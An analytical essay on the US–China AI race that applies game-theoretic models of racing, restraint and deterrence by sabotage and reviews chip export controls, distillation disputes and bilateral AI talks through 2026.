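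In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of an AI race tend to treat as one. AI might in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, but it doesn't follow that the United States could get one soon, or that trying would be its best choice once rivals reacted. Mateusz also argues that even much greater power may not be decisive, citing Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States failed despite being far stronger than its opponents. But a state that only wanted to disarm its rival would not have to govern it afterwards, which was the hard part of those wars. A government can also reasonably fear a rival's lead that falls well short of world domination.

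### Why the belief raises concern about relative position

According to Powell, a rival's gains matter less when using force would badly harm the rival. Between great powers, that harm would come mainly from nuclear retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list ways AI might remove the threat of retaliation, such as finding submarines at sea, tracking mobile launchers or making missile defence work. The country leading in AI could then coerce others with little harm to itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But they add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

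A lead in AI might also compound, because AI can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade's worth would take one year. Suppose A reaches that point six months before B. By the time B gets there, A has made as much progress as would have taken five years at the old rate.

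Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a lead would last. B might steal A's model or train its own on A's outputs, and catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. They also think it plausible that a state would need to be many steps ahead, rather than one, to dominate a rival with its own advanced AI.

A third reason for concern is that there may be no later round in which to retaliate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two states with a weight r of one half needed a discount factor of about 0.78 to sustain cooperation. Suppose they value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, but each year one side might also win outright and end their dealings. Cooperation then fails if the chance of that is above about 14 percent, even if cheating has no effect on who wins.

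Finally, few states can compete. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the race as a contest between two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated. Snidal's argument that outsiders dilute the concern for relative gains carries little weight here, because staying ahead of France would not reassure A if B could dominate them both.

### From enmity to the winner's advantage

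Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included rivalry in an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, so it has no reason to give up safety. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. In the model, greater enmity makes disaster more likely.

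*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a formula closer to Grieco's. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) A state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, so ψ corresponds to r. The paper concludes that rivalry traps states in a prisoner's dilemma in which they neglect safety. But under this formula a state would race even if ψ were zero, because its own capability always adds to its security. If ψ is below 1, both states prefer racing together to slowing down together, so the dilemma appears only if safety has a value of its own, which the formula leaves out.

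Roussel and colleagues include that value. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means slowing down to make the system safe. A state that pauses can still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − w, where w is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. That catastrophe inflicts a harm of C on each state. In the earlier model, disaster was never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, but here it is far worse if C is large.

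Let q be a state's chance of losing if both pause. If it expects its rival to pause, it will pause too when

C ≥ w × (1 − e^(−B)) × q / 0.15 − 1.

If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only when

C ≥ 0.85 × w × (e^B − 1) × q / 0.15 − 1.

In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. B measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning and equals 0.15/σ, where σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. The next table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states.

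| Winner's advantage w | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call this region the world of trust, the region below it preemption, and the region above it safe harmony.

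A fourth region, subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose w is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. If C is above about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does. If C is below about 3.6, the laggard will race even when the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours restraint. In their equations, though, somebody always wins, and a higher σ only means that speed has less influence on who wins. The result is therefore better evidence that states hold back when racing gives them little advantage.

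### A worked example

The following example simplifies that model and uses numbers invented for illustration. If both states pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins with probability 0.8. If either state races, there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by C, whoever wins. The table shows A's expected payoff.

| | B pauses | B races |
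|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1 − 0.5w | 0.85 − 0.68w − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.17w − 0.15C | 0.85 − 0.425w − 0.15C |

If B pauses, A does better by racing only when C is below 2.2w − 1. If B races, A does better by racing whenever w is above zero, because the catastrophe harms A equally whether or not A races. Here are the payoffs when C is 0.5.

| Outcome for A | w = 0.4 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
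| Both pause | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| A races alone | 0.707 | 0.605 |
| Both race | 0.605 | 0.350 |
| A pauses alone | 0.503 | 0.095 |

When w is 0.4, 2.2w − 1 is negative, so racing against a pausing rival is not worthwhile, however mild the catastrophe, and the game is a stag hunt. When w is 1, the loser gets nothing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma for any C below 1.2. The technology and its risks are the same in both columns, which differ only in how bad the states think it would be to lose.

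The next table shows how confident A must be that B will pause before it should pause too.

| Cost of catastrophe C | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 52% | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 24% | 45% | 68% |
| 5 | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| 10 | 6% | 11% | 16% |

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Similarly, in the example, defeat and catastrophe are equally bad if w is 1 and C is 0, and a state would then race against a pausing rival at any risk of catastrophe up to 37.5 percent.

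### Do shared dangers favour restraint?

A government that starts to believe in a decisive advantage moves to the right in the table above, towards a w of 1. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the same belief should also move it down the table. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They then identify three further dangers.

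Belief in a decisive AI advantage can lead to war. If B believes that A's project would leave it defenceless, B has a reason to attack the project before A finishes. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. If A's security is poor, B can steal the results and A gains no lead, but good security may lead B to decide that only force will work.

A system that could defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to be decisive, which would leave little time to develop safeguards.

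The third danger is to the winner's own political system, because whoever controlled the AI could dominate their fellow citizens as well as foreigners. In the example, the dangers of war and of losing control raise C, while the danger at home lowers w by making winning worth less.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, or in their words a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint against a racer. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will, so even patchy inspections might be enough. That low threshold depends mostly on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. In the earlier example, a government whose w rises from 0.4 to 1 needs C to rise from 0.5 to 2.75 to be as willing to trust its rival as before.

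They also concede that a shared danger doesn't guarantee restraint. A government might see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a system it builds, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. If it thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it will build the system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. They cut the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of dangers such as preventive war, misuse and loss of control. They also cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state with these payoffs still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races, so even slight doubt about the rival would give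 it a reason to race. Their case for restraint therefore relies on a further argument, that a state's choice influences its rival's, because B is more likely to conclude that it must race if A does.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result, that even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe may not deter states from deploying AI first. In Tan's model, a state compares deploying its AI first with letting its rival do so. If the AI is equally likely to go wrong in either case, the state faces the same expected harm from a catastrophe whichever it chooses, so that harm does not affect its decision.

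For example, suppose deployment costs 10 and works safely 85 percent of the time, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe costs each side 100. By Tan's formulas, each state would rather deploy than follow once the prize is worth more than about 12, but deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than about 29. Between those figures, in what Tan calls the suicide region, each state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. If the catastrophe cost 1,000, the second figure would rise to 188 and the first would not change.

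Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems, because they analyse different choices. Tan considers states that are already in a race and assume that somebody will deploy. This matches the right-hand column of the example, where B races and C does not affect A's choice. Katzke and Futerman consider whether to start a race, which matches the left-hand column, where B pauses and C does affect A's choice. A large shared danger can therefore keep a race from starting but fail to stop one that has begun.

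It also matters whether one state's caution makes everyone safer even when the other races. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because the careful state might win, and a state will pause even against a racer if C is high enough. But if each state thinks it is the more careful one, the danger gives both a reason to hurry. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AI is 5 percentage points less likely to fail gains an extra 5 from going first when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and an extra 50 when the loss is 1,000.

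Tan suggests sharing the prize. If the loser in the numerical example received a quarter of it, states would hold back until the prize was worth about 24 instead of 12. If the loser received half, neither state would gain by going first. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody could force it to keep that promise. The same commitment problem is what made the belief in a decisive advantage so alarming.

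### How much of a catastrophe counts

A government's reason for minding its rival's position also affects how much it fears a shared catastrophe. Suppose the concern is intrinsic, with a weight r on B's payoff. If a catastrophe costs each side C, A counts it as

−C − r × (−C) = −(1 − r)C.

At an r of 0.9, a catastrophe that costs each side 10 counts as a loss of only 1. At an r of 1 it counts as nothing, because it leaves the gap between them unchanged. Meanwhile beating B counts for more. In the worked example, racing against a rival that pauses now pays when C is below

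(2.2 + 1.2r) × w / (1 − r) − 1.

| Weight r on the rival's payoff | Racing pays if C is below (w = 0.4) | Racing pays if C is below (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 32 |

If A's concern is instrumental, the winner's advantage w already includes what B could do to A after winning, so A's r is zero and A counts the catastrophe in full. A state that fears only falling behind also counts the catastrophe in full, since nobody is ahead afterwards. Its fear instead makes losing worse, as if w were multiplied by 1 + k. With a w of 0.4 and a k of 1, such a state would race against a pausing rival if C were below about 0.8.

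Two governments might both say they would rather risk disaster than lose, but for different reasons. If one expects to be conquered if it loses, evidence that the AI is more dangerous than it thought could change its mind. The same evidence would have much less effect on a government that simply can't bear to see its rival win. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model can each represent either attitude, so neither number alone is enough to predict how a government would respond to such evidence.

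### When rivals can watch and respond

In the models above, each side makes a single choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two players watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. The players are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own AI capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the top speed at which a firm can develop AI. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the firms stay level with safety research once they are tied. They summarise the danger along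 the path of a race in one number, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety research can't sustain pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

For instance, if α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Speed of safety research g | Pacing possible if the hazard is at least | Racing ruled out if the hazard is above |
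|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. A higher risk of disaster also favours restraint, as does patience if the risk grows as the race goes on. Secrecy makes restraint harder because if rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it, the maker can build a larger lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint collapses if the delay before rivals see the model is too long, but at high levels it survives any delay.

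Surprisingly, firms that are more exposed to each other's progress, and so have a higher β, can sustain restraint at a lower risk of disaster. If the risk is the same however far a firm gets ahead of safety research, raising β from 1 to 1.5 at a g of 0.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged. A firm in this model gets nothing from its rival's losses, so a larger β makes the rival's response more painful without making cheating more tempting. An instrumental concern for relative position can thus support restraint, whereas an intrinsic one, represented by the weight r in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, raises the discount factor needed for cooperation.

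This result depends on the assumptions that a firm that falls behind can still respond and that neither firm can win permanently, however large its lead. If a lead could become decisive, a threat to race later would deter much less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a race for dominance endangers everyone but put little faith in promises of restraint. They think a moratorium would be ineffective without verification and the threat of force, and that an American crash programme would invite attack. They instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that made a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, by secret interference or cyberattacks if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are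 fairly easy to sabotage.

In the worked example with a w of 1 and a C of 0.5, racing alone was worth 0.605 and mutual pausing 0.5. Suppose B can sabotage A's project with a 60 percent chance of success. If the sabotage succeeds, both sides get the same payoffs as if both had paused, except that A also loses 0.1 in wrecked equipment, which leaves it with 0.4. Racing is now worth 0.4 × 0.605 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.482 to A, less than the 0.5 from mutual pausing, so A pauses.

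B must also be willing to carry out the threat. Sabotage gives it a 60 percent chance of getting 0.5 instead of 0.095, an expected gain of about 0.24. If sabotage had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, B would go through with it only if its loss from the war would be less than about 5, or five times the value of a safe win. When w is smaller, B has less to lose by letting A win, so its threat is harder to believe. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes racing more tempting and threats to stop it more credible.

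Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence would be stable. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state make the same progress without huge data centres, so sabotage could delay a project but probably not end it. If states protected their projects well against hackers and spies, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Both sides must also understand where the limits are, and AI is harder to count than warheads. A government that wrongly believed its rival was close to a breakthrough might attack a data centre that posed no danger.

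Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also leaves governments less worried about losing control. That might change if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

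## What do American and Chinese AI policies show about concern for relative position?

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which companies need to train and run AI models (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He rejected American officials' earlier view that it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in important technologies.

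To see how much the two aims differ, suppose that each generation of chips is twice as powerful as the last and that China can buy chips but can't make its own.

| New generations since the start | American lead if China may buy chips two generations old | American lead if the limit never moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 64 times |

The old aim suits a state that only wants to avoid losing ground. Under the new one, every increase in the lead has value, as it does in Grieco's formula. But Sullivan's interest in the lead was instrumental and based on a direct security risk. He said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation, and that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in its military equipment.

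### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded by selling China slower versions that stayed within the limits. A year later the bureau restricted those too, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

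In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights, or learned parameters, of certain closed AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system.

President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The bureau set the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and a seller may ship at most half as many to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. One stated purpose is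 to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

This is a much more modest aim than Sullivan's, since the rule keeps America ahead but lets China narrow the ratio between them. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, according to the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Suppose those shares are 70 and 10 units, and American firms add 20 units while Chinese firms add 10. The sales meet the two-to-one ratio, but the American lead falls from 7:1 to 4.5:1.

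Commercial interest explains the H200 decision best. According to Kahl, the administration believed that selling "good enough" chips would earn revenue and strengthen American technical standards without endangering the lead. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would have refused the sales.

Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, and that he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If Bessent is right, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later. This resembles the concern for autonomy that Grieco described, though the conditions of sale may also have deterred buyers.

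The United States tightened the controls again in November 2026. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a threshold of roughly 760 H200s. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips will be diverted from there.

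A Norwegian data centre can buy the chips to serve a German company, but the seller needs a licence if the same chips will serve a Chinese one. Real policy is seldom this close to an experiment, since only the beneficiary changes. The seller would earn the same either way, so commercial interest can't explain the difference. The rule covers Chinese companies with no known military ties, which suggests a concern about China's position as a whole. But officials can't easily tell which companies will share computing power with the army, so a government worried only about weapons might write the same rule.

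Trade talks suggest that the United States worries about what China could do with its gains, rather than objecting to every Chinese gain. Washington and Beijing have proposed tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of each other's non-strategic goods, according to AsiaOne. The United States is restricting chips while allowing trade in farm goods, as a government with that worry would. A government that objected to every Chinese gain would resist the tariff cuts as well.

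No single weight r describes American policy over these four years, or even across the government at any one time. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, and Bessent had said he disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions.

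### The AI Action Plan

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That goal goes beyond defensive positionality, since a state can avoid falling behind without dominating anyone. The plan's contents are more ordinary, and its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

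Most of the first two pillars would appeal to a government that cared only about its own country's income. Fewer regulations and more data centres could make American companies richer even if China had no AI industry. The third pillar includes stricter enforcement of the chip controls, which cannot be explained without a concern about China. Talk of a race may also have helped the administration win support for deregulation it wanted anyway.

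### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of distilling its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

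TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the American agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They objected to its use to extract restricted capabilities.

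Distillation speeds up diffusion, the main way a technological lead shrinks. Both a government trying to preserve its lead and a company whose customers might switch to a cheaper copy would want to stop distillation. American companies' terms of service forbid using their models' outputs to build any competitor, Chinese or not, so the companies' complaints are weak evidence of concern about relative position. The involvement of three security agencies is somewhat better evidence, because a purely commercial dispute would not normally interest them.

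It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Just Security argues that engineering alone does not explain their apparent efficiency. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last once companies got better at detecting distillation.

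### How large is the American lead?

The gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three by spring 2026, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Kahl thought in January 2026 that the difference was already marginal for many everyday tasks, such as summarising documents or writing routine code.

These comparisons cover only released models. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the two countries' laboratories may be larger than the comparisons show. The American lead in computing power is larger than the lead in released models, at about seven to one by Kahl's figures.

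The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the United States was tightening its chip controls, and the Asia Society takes this as evidence that denying China computing power can't preserve the American lead. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls, which weakens the inference. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had for decades assumed a durable lead over China.

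### Is there a race to win?

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl argues that the two countries are competing in several fields and may each lead in some. American companies have the most advanced models and the most computing power. Chinese companies could win more users worldwide with cheaper models and could be better at putting AI into robots and factories. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and thinks the H200 sales make it more likely. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, had already counted at least five separate races.

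Others deny that the contest has an end. The Asia Society argues that there is no threshold at which an AI system becomes all-powerful, and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further, arguing that the race isn't worth running.

The case for a winnable race depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research, which could make even a three-month lead worth years of progress at the old rate. A four-year monopoly would then be very long. Better models might also design better robots and chips, so a lead in one of Kahl's fields could spread to the rest. The gap has narrowed recently, which shows that leads have been hard to keep while people did most of the research, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard they would be to keep once AI did most of it.

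Some arguments for staying ahead don't assume that the race ends with a winner. Bessent thinks American laboratories need their lead to defend against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. An essay from the think tank NIPP (2026) treats AI as a way to gain power to shape the world order, about which the two countries disagree. On either view, even a modest lead is useful, and a government could reasonably mind losing it.

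If Kahl is right, the United States and China may find it easier to reach an agreement than talk of a race suggests, provided that each country values its own speciality more than it fears the other's.

### Chinese views of the race

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the idea of a race hides how much the American and Chinese AI industries depend on shared supply chains, talent and open-source software. Xiao also argues that it encourages speed over safety and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao worries especially that a government will mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack when it has little time to check.

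Such a mistake is a real danger, but it is less clear that the word "race" itself does much harm. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment, most messages about competition with China barely changed Americans' views, although officials may react differently.

China's official language stresses mutual benefit, but this doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to relative position. A commerce ministry spokesman described the latest trade talks as "win-win cooperation", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yet a country that is behind has good reason to oppose export controls and talk of dominance, and China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make it a world leader by 2030. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao accepts that no major power wants to fall behind. In the same volume, Sun Chenghao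 suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

### What could rivals still share?

Some safety research would help a rival catch up. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort joint research by four risks:

- It may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It may improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
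- It may reveal sensitive information, for example when experts test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The second risk involves relative gains. Suppose a new safety method is worth 3 to each side, but also makes the follower's models more capable, which is worth another 1 to the follower. Under the formula V − rW, sharing the method is worth 3 − 4r to the leader, where r is the weight on the follower's gain, so the leader shares only if r is below 3/4. Without the extra 1, the leader would share at any r below 1. A leader with an instrumental concern for relative gains would worry only about the extra 1, since safer models in the other country make everyone safer.

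Some safety research has already made AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, was partly a safety technique, but it also made the models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the most suitable areas for cooperation may be research on shared protocols and on verification, which means checking whether others are keeping an agreement. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

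### Why a pause favours the leader

Countries find it harder to agree on limits to AI development than on shared research, because the terms of a limit determine who gains. Suppose American laboratories are three months ahead of Chinese ones, both normally advance at the same speed, and the two countries are considering a six-month pause.

| Terms of the pause | Position after six months |
|---|---|
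| Both countries stop where they are | United States three months ahead |
| Neither may go beyond America's present level | Level |
| Only American laboratories stop | China three months ahead |

The terms in the first row preserve the leader's position, much as the naval ratios of 1922 did. China has been catching up, so it would give up the further progress it expected to make on the United States. It might still accept if it feared that the American lead was about to grow. Under the equal ceiling in the second row, the United States would lose its whole lead in models, but it would keep its lead in chips and could pull ahead again afterwards.

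Two proposals from 2026 address this problem in different ways. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. An international arrangement could avoid the outcome in the third row, but only if China joined and the tools worked.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If the wait delayed American progress by its full length and China didn't wait, most or all of a lead of two or three months would disappear. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models. In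 an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that denying China chips would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. On this argument, a lead can be used for safety work, and export controls help make that possible.

Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

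### Official talks in 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and in September they agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

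Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition".

That probably explains why they could agree. An incident channel gives neither side better models, and a promise to keep humans involved applies equally to both. The promise is also easy to make, since neither government has described a way to check it. Testing methods are more sensitive, because they can reveal what a country's models can do. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials count such insight into China's progress as a reason to hold the talks.

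Neither government has announced a limit on training or on computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.
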